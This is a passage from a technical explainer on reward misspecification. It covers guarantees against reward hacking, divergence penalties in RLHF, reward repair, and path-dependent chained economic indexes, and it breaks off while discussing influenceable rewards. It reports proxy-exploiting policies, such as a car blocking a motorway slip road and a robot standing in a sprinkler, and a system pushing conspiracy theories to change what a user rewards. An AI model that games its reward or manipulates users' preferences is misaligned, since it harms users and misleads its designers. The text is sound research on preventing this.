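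The best new bound lowers this figure to 8.2, or to 4.1 with more detailed measurements. Both are still too large to guarantee any improvement in this example. The 8.2 bound would fall below 1 if, for example, δ and the expected total divergence over the whole text were each one-ninth as large. These bounds describe the worst case, so they don't show that training at this length usually fails.

A small average divergence isn't enough for these guarantees, because the model's behaviour could change completely after one rare beginning of a text while the average stayed close to zero. Li and colleagues therefore leave an entire text out of the update if the divergence at any of its tokens is too large. But this check covers only texts that the old policy produced, which are unlikely to include a beginning that the old policy almost never produces.

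## How far an imperfect reward can be followed

Kakade and Langford's limits on step size assume that the designer has the right rewards and is unsure only about how often the new policy will visit each state. If the rewards are wrong, almost any proxy ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. But a designer who can bound the error can still identify changes that must be improvements. Karwowski and colleagues use a bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues use the correlation between the two, measured on existing behaviour.

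### A limit on the angle

Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the projected proxy and the projected true reward is at most θ. Let d be a change in occupancies, and let ‖d‖ be its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Karwowski and colleagues' Theorem 1 implies that the change cannot lower the return under any true reward within the angle θ if and only if

(rise in proxy return) / ‖d‖ ≥ sin θ × (length of the projected proxy)

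The left-hand side is the slope of the proxy return, its rise per unit of distance. The steepest possible slope is the length of the projected proxy, so the slope must be at least sin θ times its maximum. This factor is 17% for an angle of 10 degrees, 50% for 30 degrees, and 87% for 60 degrees.

To prove this, let φ be the angle between the change and the projected proxy, so that the slope is cos φ times its maximum. A true reward within θ of the proxy is at most φ + θ away from the change. If φ + θ is at most 90 degrees, the change can't lower the true return. If it is more than 90 degrees, we can turn the proxy away from the change until the angle between them exceeds 90 degrees, which gives a possible true reward under which the return falls. The condition cos φ ≥ sin θ is equivalent to φ + θ ≤ 90°. The paper states the theorem for angles up to 180 degrees, but the argument works only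 up to 90.

In the earlier example with one state and three actions, the proxy rewards are (3, 1, 0). Switching from using the actions equally to always taking action one raises the proxy return by 1.67 over a distance of 0.82. This slope is 94% of the maximum, so φ is about 19 degrees. The change is therefore an improvement under every true reward within 71 degrees of the proxy.

### When to stop steepest ascent

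Even with a guarantee about the start and end of training, a policy in between may be better. Karwowski and colleagues study steepest ascent, which always moves the occupancies in the feasible direction that raises the proxy return fastest. From an interior point, this is the direction of the projected proxy. If the angle between the rewards is below 90 degrees, the true return also rises at first. When the path meets a boundary of the feasible set, it must turn, and the true return may then fall.

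The table follows the earlier path for the proxy (3, 1, 0), which turns at (0.75, 0.25, 0), where action three's share reaches zero. It adds a second possible set of true rewards, (2, 3, 0), which is 60 degrees from the proxy, compared with 22 degrees for (3, 2, 0).

| Part of the path | Slope as a share of the maximum | True return with (3, 2, 0) | True return with (2, 3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal use to (0.75, 0.25, 0) | 100% | 1.67 → 2.75 | 1.67 → 2.25 |
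| (0.75, 0.25, 0) to (1, 0, 0) | 65% | 2.75 → 3 | 2.25 → 2 |

The stopping rule applies the theorem to each part of the path and stops before the first part that fails. With a limit of 60 degrees, the slope must be at least 87% of its maximum, so training stops at (0.75, 0.25, 0). This avoids a loss of 0.25 if the true rewards are (2, 3, 0), but misses a gain of 0.25 if they are (3, 2, 0). With a limit of 30 degrees, training continues to the end, because the slope is 65% of its maximum and only 50% is required.

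The slope of the proxy return never increases along a path of steepest ascent. If a later part were steeper than an earlier one, a straight line from the start of the earlier part to the end of the later one would have been steeper than the earlier part. So once a part of the path fails the test, every later part fails too. This also explains why harm becomes more likely as optimisation continues.

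The inequality in the paper's pseudocode is reversed. The loop continues while the slope is at or below the threshold, but the theorem requires training to continue only while the slope is at or above it.

Karwowski and colleagues also state that the rule finds the point on the path with the best worst-case return. If we measure return as a gain over the starting policy, this is true for the triangle in the example but not in general. With three or more dimensions, a step can lower the return under one possible true reward while raising the lowest return among all of them. The rule may then stop before it reaches the best worst-case point, but it still guarantees that the return has not fallen under any possible true reward.

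The guarantee depends entirely on the angle. If the designer assumes a limit of 30 degrees and the true rewards are (2, 3, 0), the rule lets training continue to (1, 0, 0), and the true return falls by 0.25, as it would without the rule.

### What early stopping costs

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in their experiments with randomly drawn and blended rewards, using ten proxies for each true reward. The environments were grids of up to 14 × 14 squares, grids with a cliff, branching trees, and environments with random transitions and up to 512 states. They also varied the discount factor and the share of rewards equal to zero, and trained policies by two methods at 27 levels of optimisation pressure. The experiments produced 30,400 data points.

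The stopping rule prevented every fall in the true return, including in the 19.3% of cases where the return had risen and then fallen, but it also lost a large part of the true return. A range in the table means that the two training methods gave different figures.

| Environment | Average loss from stopping early | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |
| Trees | 20–21% | 9–10% |
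| Grids | 29–31% | 21–22% |
| Grids with a rewarded path | 41% | 36–37% |
| Grids with a cliff | 44% | 42–44% |

The losses are large because the rule stops as soon as any possible true return would fall, even if most would keep rising. In about four fifths of the cases there was no fall to prevent. Even when there was a fall, a line fitted to the results suggests that stopping early gives a higher true return on average only if the fall exceeds about a fifth of the range between the worst and best true returns. Smaller angles led to smaller losses.

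Early stopping therefore suits tasks where a fall in the true return would be much worse than a missed improvement. If a fall is no worse than a missed gain of the same size, these experiments support training to the end.

### A limit on the correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. They argue that designers usually choose a proxy with some typical behaviour in mind, and that the proxy matches the true reward well for that behaviour. For example, when people drive normally, higher average speeds go with shorter journeys. But a policy trained to maximise average speed learned to stop a car on a motorway slip road, which blocked the traffic behind it from joining and let the cars on the motorway go faster.

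Let x be the base policy's occupancies and y the new policy's, both scaled to sum to 1. We measure each reward in standard deviations from its average under the base policy. Let r be the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy, and let g be the rise in proxy return. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence measures how far the occupancies have moved:

χ² = Σₛ,ₐ (y(s, a) − x(s, a))² / x(s, a)

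If r is positive and the new policy takes no action in a state where the base policy never takes it, then

rise in true return ≥ (1/r) [g − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

To derive this, write P for the standardised proxy and T for the standardised true reward, and consider the difference P − rT. Under the base policy its average is 0 and its variance is 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r². Moving from x to y changes its average by

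Σ (y − x)(P − rT) = Σ [√x (P − rT)] · [(y − x)/√x]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths, which here are √(1 − r²) and √χ². This sum is the change in the average of P − rT, which equals g minus r times the rise in true return. Rearranging gives the bound.

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy return rises by one standard deviation. If the divergence is 1, the true return rises by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. If the divergence is 4, the lower bound is (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so we can't tell whether the true return has risen or fallen. The true return is guaranteed to rise only if the divergence is below about 2.8.

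A high correlation with the true reward does not by itself make a proxy safe to maximise. Suppose a base policy takes each of two actions 49.5% of the time and a third action 1% of the time. The true rewards are (1, 0, 0) and the proxy rewards are (1, 0, 2). The proxy is badly wrong about the third action, but the base policy takes that action so rarely that the correlation is still 0.92. A policy that maximises the proxy always takes the third action, so the true return falls from 0.495 to 0.

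The divergence for that change is 99, far too large for the bound to guarantee an improvement. Switching to always taking action one has a divergence of 1.02, and the bound guarantees that the true return rises by at least 0.30. The actual rise is 0.505.

The bound suggests subtracting a multiple of √χ² from the proxy return during training, with a smaller multiple for a higher correlation. Training this way doesn't always make progress. For every correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct problems in which some policy improves on the base policy under both the proxy and the true reward, but the bound never rises above zero.

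### The worst case over all correlated rewards

The bound is not the best possible. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, find the reward that gives the lowest true return among all rewards with correlation r. In standard deviations, the rise in true return under that reward is

rg − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − g²)

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a divergence of 1, this guarantees a rise of 0.8 instead of 0.5. At a divergence of 4 it gives −0.24. The formula is better at estimating the size of a gain, but it becomes positive at exactly the same point as Laidlaw and colleagues' bound, when

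g / √χ² > √(1 − r²)

This condition has the same form as Karwowski and colleagues' test. If we divide each change in occupancy by the square root of the base occupancy, √χ² is the length of the change and g is its component along the proxy. The correlation r is then the cosine of an angle whose sine is √(1 − r²). The two tests measure distance differently, because under the χ² divergence a move counts as much longer if it is towards something the base policy rarely does.

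When there is one state and the base policy uses three actions equally often, the two measures of distance are proportional. The proxy rewards (3, 1, 0) and the true rewards (3, 2, 0) have a correlation of 0.93, which is the cosine of 22 degrees. If the policy changes to always taking action one, Laidlaw and colleagues' bound guarantees that the true return rises by at least 1.09. In the exact worst case, it rises by 1.33, which is also the actual rise.

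Liu and colleagues train policies to maximise this worst case. In most of their tests, these policies did better than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method under the least favourable correlated rewards. That comparison favours policies trained for the worst case, but the new policies also remained competitive under the true reward. A variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration. This excludes many implausible rewards and shows which features the policy is most vulnerable to. The variant's advantage shrank when the true reward depended on features left out of the sum.

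Both formulas need the ratio of new to base occupancies, which a neural network has to estimate. In the experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues' original method trained this network too little, and the resulting policies still went to places that the base policy rarely or never visited. The ratio matters most in those places, and there is least data there for estimating it. Training the network for longer reduced the problem.

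### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties on divergence in five environments:

- In the traffic simulator, the proxy is average speed and the true reward depends on commuting time.
- In a pandemic simulator, the proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns.
- In a simulator of diabetes treatment, the proxy puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health.
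- For a language model, a small reward model serves as the proxy and a much larger one as the true reward.
- In a small grid, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered.

The table shows median true returns over five training runs, where higher is better. Both penalties use the χ² divergence, one between action probabilities and the other between occupancies. The traffic and diabetes figures are in thousands.

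| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancies | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Same as actions | Not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

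Training on the proxy alone produced a worse policy than the base policy in every environment, while adding a penalty on occupancies always produced a better one. The penalty recovered most of the possible gain in the diabetes simulator but only about a tenth of it in the pandemic simulator. In the tomato grid, training with the penalty did better than training on the true reward, so training on the true reward must not have found the best policy.

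These figures are for the best strength of each penalty, chosen by looking at the true return. Liu and colleagues point out that a designer who doesn't know the true reward can't choose the strength this way. They instead chose the correlation that gave the best worst-case return, which ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for diabetes. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the correlation.

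### Why a limit on action probabilities is not enough

Developers who train language models on human feedback usually include a penalty on KL divergence (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*). The penalty discourages the model from giving responses very different probabilities than a reference model would. It is easier to calculate than a penalty on occupancies, but in most other settings it can allow large changes in what happens.

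Laidlaw and colleagues prove this with a four-state example. We can fill in numbers for a correlation of 0.8 and a discount factor of 0.99. The robot spends 45% of its discounted time in each of two states where the rewards agree, at 1 in the first and −1 in the second. It spends 5% in each of two other states, where the true rewards are 1 and −1 but the proxy swaps them. In the third state, the robot can stay or move permanently to the fourth, and under the base policy it moves with a probability of 1% at each step.

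A new policy raises this probability to 2%. The action probabilities change in only one state, by one percentage point. But the robot now spends only 3.3% of its time in the third state and 6.7% in the fourth. The proxy return rises from 0 to 0.033, and the true return falls from 0 to −0.033.

With a discount factor closer to 1, the same fall requires an even smaller change in action probabilities. At a discount factor of 0.999, the true return still falls by about 0.033 if the base policy leaves with a probability of one in a thousand and the new one with two in a thousand. So a penalty that depends only on action probabilities can become arbitrarily small without reducing the harm. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this happens for a wide family of penalties, including those based on KL and χ² divergence, however strong the designer makes them.

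The bound on occupancies does not guarantee that the change is an improvement. The χ² divergence between the distributions of time across states before and after the change is 0.011, so the proxy gain would need to be at least √(0.36 × 0.011) = 0.063. Something similar happened in the diabetes simulator, where a policy that tended to give slightly less insulin at each step took patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

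Language models are an exception if we treat a prompt as a state and the whole response as one action. The model doesn't affect which prompt it receives, so a divergence between response probabilities is also a divergence between occupancies. If we instead treat each token as an action, the KL divergences still match, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each text. Laidlaw and colleagues expect this equivalence to fail for models that use tools or hold long conversations, where the model's actions affect its later inputs.

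Even where the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, the choice of divergence matters. In the example with a rare third action, the χ² divergence is 97 times as large for always taking action three as for always taking action one. The KL divergence is less than seven times as large, so it discourages the rare action much less. In the language-model experiment, the best χ² penalty gave a true return of 16.94 and the best KL penalty gave 16.81. This difference is small compared with the variation of about 0.27 between runs with the KL penalty.

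### What the designer has to know

The angle describes the proxy's accuracy over every feasible policy, including policies that nobody has tried. A designer who knows an upper limit on the angle can compare any two policies, but that limit is hard to establish. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the method and data used to learn the proxy, or by having experts evaluate the true reward directly. The test also requires estimating occupancies, and in large environments these estimates are noisy and take a lot of computation.

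The correlation describes only what happens under the base policy, so the designer can estimate it from a sample of existing behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the proxy's mean squared error on such a sample is at most a fraction ε of the variance of the true reward, the correlation is at least 1 − ε. An error of 20% of the variance therefore implies a correlation of at least 0.8. Tightening their algebra slightly raises this bound to √(1 − ε), or about 0.89. The designer still needs true rewards for the sample, and the estimate would be misleadingly high if the judges consistently made the same mistake.

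The designer also needs a base policy that takes a wide enough range of actions. If the base policy never takes an action in some state, the proxy's value for that action there has no effect on the correlation and could be wrong by any amount. The bound therefore gives no guarantee for a policy that takes such an action, however good the action is. Steepest ascent needs an interior starting point for a different reason, which is that it can't otherwise begin in the direction of the projected proxy.

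Potential-based shaping doesn't change the projected reward, so it leaves the angle unchanged, but it can change the correlation. In the two-room example, if the base policy is equally likely to clean or leave in each room, the correlation between the true rewards (1, 0, 3, 0) and their shaped version (0, 0, 1, −3) is only 0.53.

This matters if the shaped version is the proxy. Going to the kitchen and cleaning there would double the base policy's true return, from 1.5 to 3. The proxy return would rise by 0.69 standard deviations, but with a divergence of 1.67, it would have to rise by at least 1.09 to guarantee an improvement. The correlation bound therefore doesn't guarantee that the change is an improvement, even though the proxy ranks all policies correctly. So a low correlation doesn't prove that a proxy is bad, because the proxy may differ from the true reward only in ways that don't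 affect the ranking.

### Repairing the proxy

When a test fails, the designer can look for better information about the reward instead of stopping. Karwowski and colleagues describe a procedure that pauses steepest ascent whenever the next part of the path might lower the true return. The designer then supplies a more accurate proxy and a smaller limit on the angle before the ascent continues. If these estimates converge on the true reward, the procedure ends at an optimal policy after a finite number of updates.

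*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* takes a similar approach without requiring an angle or a correlation. Its method keeps the original proxy and learns a correction for each transition between states. After each round of comparisons with the reference policy, it updates the correction and retrains the policy.

The paper proves that if the trained policy is the same in two successive rounds, its true return is at least as high as the reference policy's. If the reference policy were better, the judgements from the earlier round would have shown this, and the corrected reward would have ranked the reference policy higher. The trained policy would then not have been optimal under that reward, so training would have produced a different policy.

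This argument needs strong assumptions. Judges must compare every pair of possible trajectories from the two policies without error, and must judge each trajectory by how far its choices fall short of optimal ones. The corrected reward must agree with every judgement, and each round of training must find an optimal policy. The proof does not guarantee that the policy will stop changing.

The experiments used the traffic, pandemic, diabetes and tomato environments, and simulated judgements with some random errors. Within the number of judgements allowed, the method matched or beat every alternative, including one that learned a reward from scratch and one that used Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties with the original proxy. It usually did so even with a random reference policy, which would be a poor choice for a penalty designed to keep the new policy close to the reference.

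Training for longer on the repaired reward gave the same or better results in the traffic and pandemic simulators, but eventually worsened performance in the diabetes simulator. So a repaired reward can be good enough for the amount of training used while repairing it but fail under stronger optimisation.

### Errors that help training

A larger error counts as worse under both the angle and the correlation. But a larger error doesn't always make policy-gradient training worse, because the path of training depends on how often the policy already produces each output. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* shows that a wrong reward can lead to a good policy faster than the true reward does.

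Suppose a language model can give one excellent answer with a true reward of 1, one mediocre answer with a reward of 0.8, or any of 70 bad answers with a reward of −1. It gives the mediocre answer 29% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. The model scores each answer and converts the scores into probabilities. In the paper's simplest setting, training changes each score at a rate equal to the answer's probability multiplied by its advantage, which is the answer's reward minus the current average reward.

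The average reward is −0.458, so the advantages of the excellent and mediocre answers are 1.458 and 1.258. But the mediocre answer is 29 times as likely as the excellent one, so its score rises 25 times as fast. As the mediocre answer becomes more likely, all the other answers become less likely, including the excellent one, whose probability initially falls by about 9% per unit of training time.

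Suppose a proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer a reward of −1. The excellent answer is then the only one with a positive advantage, and its probability rises from the start by about 2% per unit of time. The angle between this proxy and the true reward is 42 degrees, which is a substantial error by that measure. The paper proves that such an error can save an arbitrarily long time if the excellent answer is rare enough at the start.

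Giving the wrong reward to an answer that is very unlikely at the start barely changes training over a fixed period. The same is usually true if the wrong reward is below the current average, unless the answer is actually the best one. A designer who counts these errors when estimating the angle might stop training much earlier than necessary.

These results are consistent with the guarantees. Karwowski and colleagues' theorem and Laidlaw and colleagues' bound both compare two policies regardless of how training produced them. But both describe the worst possible true reward, so neither predicts which of two proxies will train a better policy.

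In one experiment, researchers trained a language model to follow two instructions at once. One instruction might be to start the response with a verb. The researchers compared a reward that gave partial credit, half a point for each instruction followed, with one that gave a point only if the model followed both. When one instruction was much easier than the other at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while the stricter reward could teach both. When the model was about equally likely to follow either instruction at the start, both rewards tended to work well.

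The paper also examined how well standard measures of accuracy predict the results of training. The researchers trained each of four language models with 13 reward models and recorded how much the true reward increased. Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it ranks a preferred response first. This measure was usually a better predictor when mistakes that were probably harmless were ignored, but its correlation with the increase in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

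## Weights that change along the way

A designer who repairs a reward between rounds of training scores each round with different weights, and may add up the gains to measure overall progress. Economists do something similar when they measure growth over decades. First-year prices become less relevant over time, so economists usually update the prices at every step and combine the results. The total can then depend on what happened between the start and the end, and it can show a gain even when everything has returned to where it started.

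### Chained indexes

A chained index compares each year with the next, using prices from one or both of those years, and multiplies the results. *Chain Indices of the Cost of Living and the Path-Dependence Problem* (Oulton, 2007) describes how statistical agencies adopted this method. European Union countries chain the old-weight index every year to measure national output, and the United States chains the Fisher average of the old-weight and new-weight indexes. Chaining keeps the weights up to date and reduces the error from ignoring how consumers respond to price changes.

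Suppose the consumer with utility √(xy) goes from (4, 4) to (9, 1) in several steps, buying each bundle at prices that make it their best choice. The chained indexes below assume that x is multiplied by one fixed factor at every step and y by another.

| Number of steps | Chained at old prices | Chained at new prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.755 | 0.745 |

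Both columns approach 0.75, which is the ratio of the utilities, 3/4. Their common limit is the Divisia index, named after the economist François Divisia, who proposed it in the 1920s. Over a very short time, the index grows by

d log Y = Σᵢ bᵢ d log qᵢ

where bᵢ is the share of spending that goes to good i. Adding up this growth along the path gives the total. Baqaee and Burstein (2021), in *Welfare and Output with Income Effects and Taste Shocks*, note that chaining at old prices and chaining at new prices are two ways of approximating the same integral. This consumer always spends half their money on each good, so the index grows by ½ d log x + ½ d log y, which is exactly the growth of log √(xy).

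An index that compares only two situations also involves a path between them, even if nobody specifies one. Balk (2005) finds in *Divisia price and quantity indices* that every such formula is equivalent to integrating along some path between the two situations.

### When only the end points matter

The Divisia index gives the right answer for √(xy) whatever path the consumer takes from (4, 4) to (9, 1). To see why, write the index's growth as p · dq / (p · q). If the consumer's tastes are fixed and they buy some of every good, prices are proportional to marginal utilities, so we can replace p with the gradient of utility:

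d log Y = (∇U · dq) / (∇U · q) = dU / (∇U · q)

Doubling both goods doubles √(xy). For any utility function with this property, ∇U · q equals U by Euler's theorem. Each small step then adds dU/U to the index, so the total is the change in log U, which depends only on the end points.

Charles Hulten proved the general condition in 1973. *Growth Accounting* (Hulten 2009) restates it as a requirement that the weights come from the gradient of one fixed function, called a potential function. For the index to be independent of the path, this function must also be homothetic, which for a consumer means buying goods in the same proportions at every income when prices are fixed. The prices p can be a rescaled version of ∇U rather than equal to it, but the weights p/(p · q) must be the gradient of a single function.

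Real consumers don't satisfy this condition. Oulton points out that food fell from 25% to 15% of British household spending between 1975 and 1999. Samuelson and Swamy called the assumption of fixed proportions the "Santa Claus hypothesis" (quoted in Hillinger 2002, *A General Theory of Price and Quantity Aggregation and Welfare Measurement*).

Even with fixed tastes and continuous measurement, the index can fail if the consumer buys in different proportions at different incomes. Suppose utility is x + log y and the first good always costs 1. This consumer spends 1 on the second good and everything else on the first. As the price of the second good and the consumer's income change, the consumer moves around a loop:

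1. From (1, 8) to (1, 16). The second good accounts for half of spending, so doubling it multiplies the index by √2, or 1.41.
2. From (1, 16) to (3, 2.17), along an indifference curve. The index doesn't change.
3. From (3, 2.17) to (3, 1.08). The second good now accounts for a quarter of spending, so halving it multiplies the index by only 0.84.
4. From (3, 1.08) back to (1, 8), along an indifference curve. The index doesn't change.

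The index ends 19% higher, although the consumer has the same bundle, prices and tastes as at the start. At every step, the index moved in the same direction as utility. But it measures each change in utility relative to spending at the time. Utility rose by log 2 when spending was 2 and fell by log 2 when spending was 4, so the rise counted for more than the fall.

The remedy is to hold the standard of living fixed while prices change. In Oulton's example, the price of food rises by 20%. A household that spends 60% of its budget on food needs up to 12% more income to be as well off as before, while one that spends 15% needs at most 3% more. Oulton corrects the chained index by estimating how spending patterns respond to income, which takes much less data than estimating every response to prices. In British data on 70 products from 1974 to 2004, the result depended significantly on which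 year's standard of living was held fixed. Jaravel and Lashkari (2024), in *Measuring Growth in Consumer Welfare with Income-Dependent Preferences*, also allow spending patterns to vary with income, and measure welfare by the spending needed to reach it at constant prices.

A designer can avoid the problem of fixed proportions by adding gains instead of multiplying ratios. If the rewards always equal the gradient of an objective F, very small changes in return add up to the change in F, whether or not F is homothetic. But the designer must keep the scale of the rewards fixed. Suppose a policy change raises the return from 2 to 3. The designer then halves every reward, and a second change reverses the first, lowering the return from 1.5 to 1. The two changes in return add up to +0.5 even though the robot is back to its original policy.

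### A round trip with a false gain

Even exact gradients in fixed units can give a wrong total when the steps are finite. The gradient of √(xy) is (½, ½) at (4, 4) and (1/6, 3/2) at (9, 1). The table shows the scores for moving from (4, 4) to (9, 1) and back.

| Step | At old gradient | At new gradient | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) to (9, 1) | +1 | −3.67 | −1 |
| (9, 1) to (4, 4) | +3.67 | −1 | +1 |
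| Total | +4.67 | −4.67 | 0 |

Both steps pass the old-weight test, although the round trip changes nothing. The chained index at old prices is 1.25 × 40/18 = 2.78. If the consumer takes 100 small steps each way, as in the earlier table, the index is 1.012. Smaller steps reduce the error along a given path but don't remove it.

The errors have a predictable direction if F is concave. The change in F over each step lies between the scores at the new and old gradients. Adding up these inequalities around any closed path gives

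total at new gradients ≤ 0 ≤ total at old gradients

On any path, adding up gains measured with old gradients can overstate progress but never understate it. This matters for a designer who sets each round's rewards to match the objective at the start of the round, then adds up how much the return rose in each round.

The new-weight test can't approve a whole cycle of steps for a fixed concave objective. Suppose every step from a policy's occupancies xₖ to the next policy's occupancies xₖ₊₁ passes the test:

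∇F(xₖ₊₁) · (xₖ₊₁ − xₖ) > 0

Since the change in F is at least as large as the left-hand side, F rises at every step. The last policy therefore cannot have the same occupancies as the first, because F would then be the same for both. The proof uses only the sign of each score, so it still holds if the designer rescales the rewards by a different positive factor in each round. It also covers a fixed linear reward, whose gradient is the same everywhere.

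### Three improvements that lead back to the start

The proof fails if the objective changes. Suppose there is one state and three actions. The robot is first trained on the rewards (2, 0, 1), so it always takes action one. The designer then changes the rewards three times, and each time the robot learns the best policy for the new rewards.

| Latest rewards | Change of policy | Return at latest rewards | Return at previous rewards |
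|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 0) | Action one to action two | 1 → 2 | 2 → 0 |
| (0, 1, 2) | Action two to action three | 1 → 2 | 2 → 0 |
| (2, 0, 1) | Action three to action one | 1 → 2 | 2 → 0 |

Each of the three policy changes doubles the return, measured with the latest rewards, so the chained index is 8 and the gains add up to 3. But the robot is back to always taking action one, so under any fixed reward function the changes in return would add up to zero.

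All three steps pass the new-weight test, and more training wouldn't help, because each policy is already optimal for the rewards the robot was trained on. Comparing the policies at the previous rewards does reveal a problem. With one concave objective, a step that passes the new-weight test must also pass the old-weight test, so if a step passes only the first, the two sets of rewards did not both match the same concave objective. A designer who keeps the old reward function can check for this by scoring both policies with it.

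The check doesn't show why the rewards disagree. The old rewards may have been a poor estimate of what people wanted, or people may now want something else. If the designer has corrected a poor estimate, the latest rewards are better evidence about both policies. If people's wants have changed, the designer must also decide which wants should count.

### Better estimates of one reward

Suppose there is one true reward and each retraining brings the estimate closer to it. Errors can still send the policy in a circle, but only if they are large enough. If occupancies sum to 1 and every estimated reward is within ε of the true one, the estimated change in return is within 2ε of the true change. For example, if every estimate is within 0.1, any estimated gain above 0.2 is a real gain. Steps with estimated gains above 2ε can't form a cycle, because each one raises the true return. In the three-action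 example, every gain is 1, so estimation error could produce the cycle only if some estimated reward was off by at least 0.5.

To measure overall progress, the designer should compare the first and last policies under the best current estimate, rather than add up gains measured under earlier, worse estimates.

Developers of language models often retrain rewards in this way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict people's judgements of the language model's responses, and the language model then trains on those predictions. In iterated RLHF, people judge the new responses, and the developers retrain both models. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulates this process with a gold-standard reward model as the true reward. Overoptimisation, in which the predicted reward keeps improving while the true reward doesn't, decreased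 with each iteration as the learned rewards came closer to the true one. Improvements began to level off after three iterations, and overoptimisation never disappeared.

Restarting the language model from its original version in every iteration was the most robust method in these simulations, although it limited how far optimisation could go. A restarted model learns only from the latest reward, so it doesn't carry over behaviour learned from an earlier, worse one. The gold-standard reward stays fixed, so the results concern better estimates of that reward and don't show what happens when people's wants change.

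A designer can try to separate the two causes by asking people to repeat some of their earlier comparisons. If their answers are the same but the reward model's predictions have changed, what people want has probably stayed the same and the model has become better at estimating it. If many answers have changed in the same direction, what people want may have changed.

### Whose tastes should judge

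Changes in taste can make a chained index misleading even if the proportions in which a consumer buys goods don't depend on income. Suppose a consumer with a constant income divides it equally between two goods. The price of the second good doubles, so they buy half as much of it, and the Divisia index falls by a factor of √2, from 1 to 0.71. Their tastes then shift gradually until they spend 10% of their income on that good. The index doesn't change, because prices and total spending are constant. Next, the price returns to its original level. The second good now has a weight of 0.1, so the index rises by a factor of 2^0.1, or 1.07. When the consumer's old tastes return, all prices and quantities are back where they started, but the index is 0.76 instead of 1.

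If the same changes happen in the opposite order, the index ends at 1.32, so a chained index can show a 24% loss or a 32% gain when nothing has changed overall.

We can't avoid the problem by comparing the consumer's utility under the old tastes with their utility under the new ones. Baqaee and Burstein explain that people don't choose their age or which fads they encounter, so their purchases can't reveal which tastes they would rather have. A comparison based on choices must use the same tastes for both situations. In 1968 Franklin Fisher and Karl Shell argued for using current tastes, because practical questions about the cost of living concern people as they are now.

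Baqaee and Burstein follow this argument. They ask how much the consumer's original income would have to change, at the original prices, for someone with the final tastes to be indifferent between the original and final budgets. The answer satisfies

log change in welfare = log change in income − ∫ Σᵢ b*ᵢ d log pᵢ

Here b*ᵢ is the share of spending the consumer would devote to good i at each set of prices if they already had their final tastes and final standard of living. A chained index instead uses the shares observed at the time. In the round-trip example, the final tastes give the second good a share of one half throughout, so the price rise and fall cancel out.

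The two measures respond the same way when consumers switch goods only because relative prices change. When consumers switch because they have become richer or their tastes have changed, the welfare measure applies the new spending shares from the start, while the chained index introduces them gradually. For small changes, the chained index includes only about half the effect of this switching.

Baqaee and Burstein apply this to productivity in 61 American industries from 1947 to 2014. Industries with slow productivity growth, including many services, came to make up more of the economy. Productivity grew by 78% at the industry weights of 1947, but by only 60% on the chained measure. If the shift happened entirely because people became richer or their tastes changed, growth was 46% by the tastes and living standards of 2014 and 78% by those of 1947. If the shift was entirely a response to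 relative prices, the chained figure of 60% is right. If both causes contributed, growth would be between 46% and 60% by the standards of 2014.

The gap can also be large over short periods. By one estimate, based on American households' purchases of food and other non-durable goods, standard price indexes understated inflation for current tastes by about 1 percentage point between 2018 and 2019. Over the whole sample, which begins in 2004, the gap was 4.3 points. Prices tended to rise for the products that people came to want more. These figures assume that consumers readily substitute between similar products, and the gap is smaller if they don't.

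Baqaee and Burstein also simulate the Covid-19 recession, in which demand and supply both changed sharply. In the version where goods and inputs are hardest to substitute for one another, the value of what the economy could produce fell by 16.2% when judged by tastes before the pandemic, but by only 10.1% when judged by tastes during it. The second fall is smaller because production fell most in sectors whose output people also wanted less, such as transport.

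The order of events then affects the chained measure. If tastes change before production falls, chained consumption drops by about 10%. If tastes also return to normal before production recovers, it then rises by about 16%. Chained consumption could end up as much as 6% higher than before the recession, even though every price and quantity is back at its original level.

### Rewards that the system can influence

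The argument for using current tastes is weaker if the thing we are judging has changed them. In the productivity calculations, changes in taste have outside causes, but a recommender system or a chatbot can change what its users want. If we judge the system by what its users want afterwards, we reward it for making them easier to please.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process to include a system's influence on how a person evaluates its actions. Each step has a state and a parameter θ, which represents everything about the person that affects how they evaluate an action, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action can change both the state and θ. Each value of θ has its own reward function, so the same step can have several different rewards.

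In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. In his natural state, he gives each exposure a reward of −100. Once exposed, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and gives each further exposure a reward of +100. The table lists the scores for three exposures in a row.

| Reward function used | Total for three exposures | Best policy over three steps |
|---|---|---|
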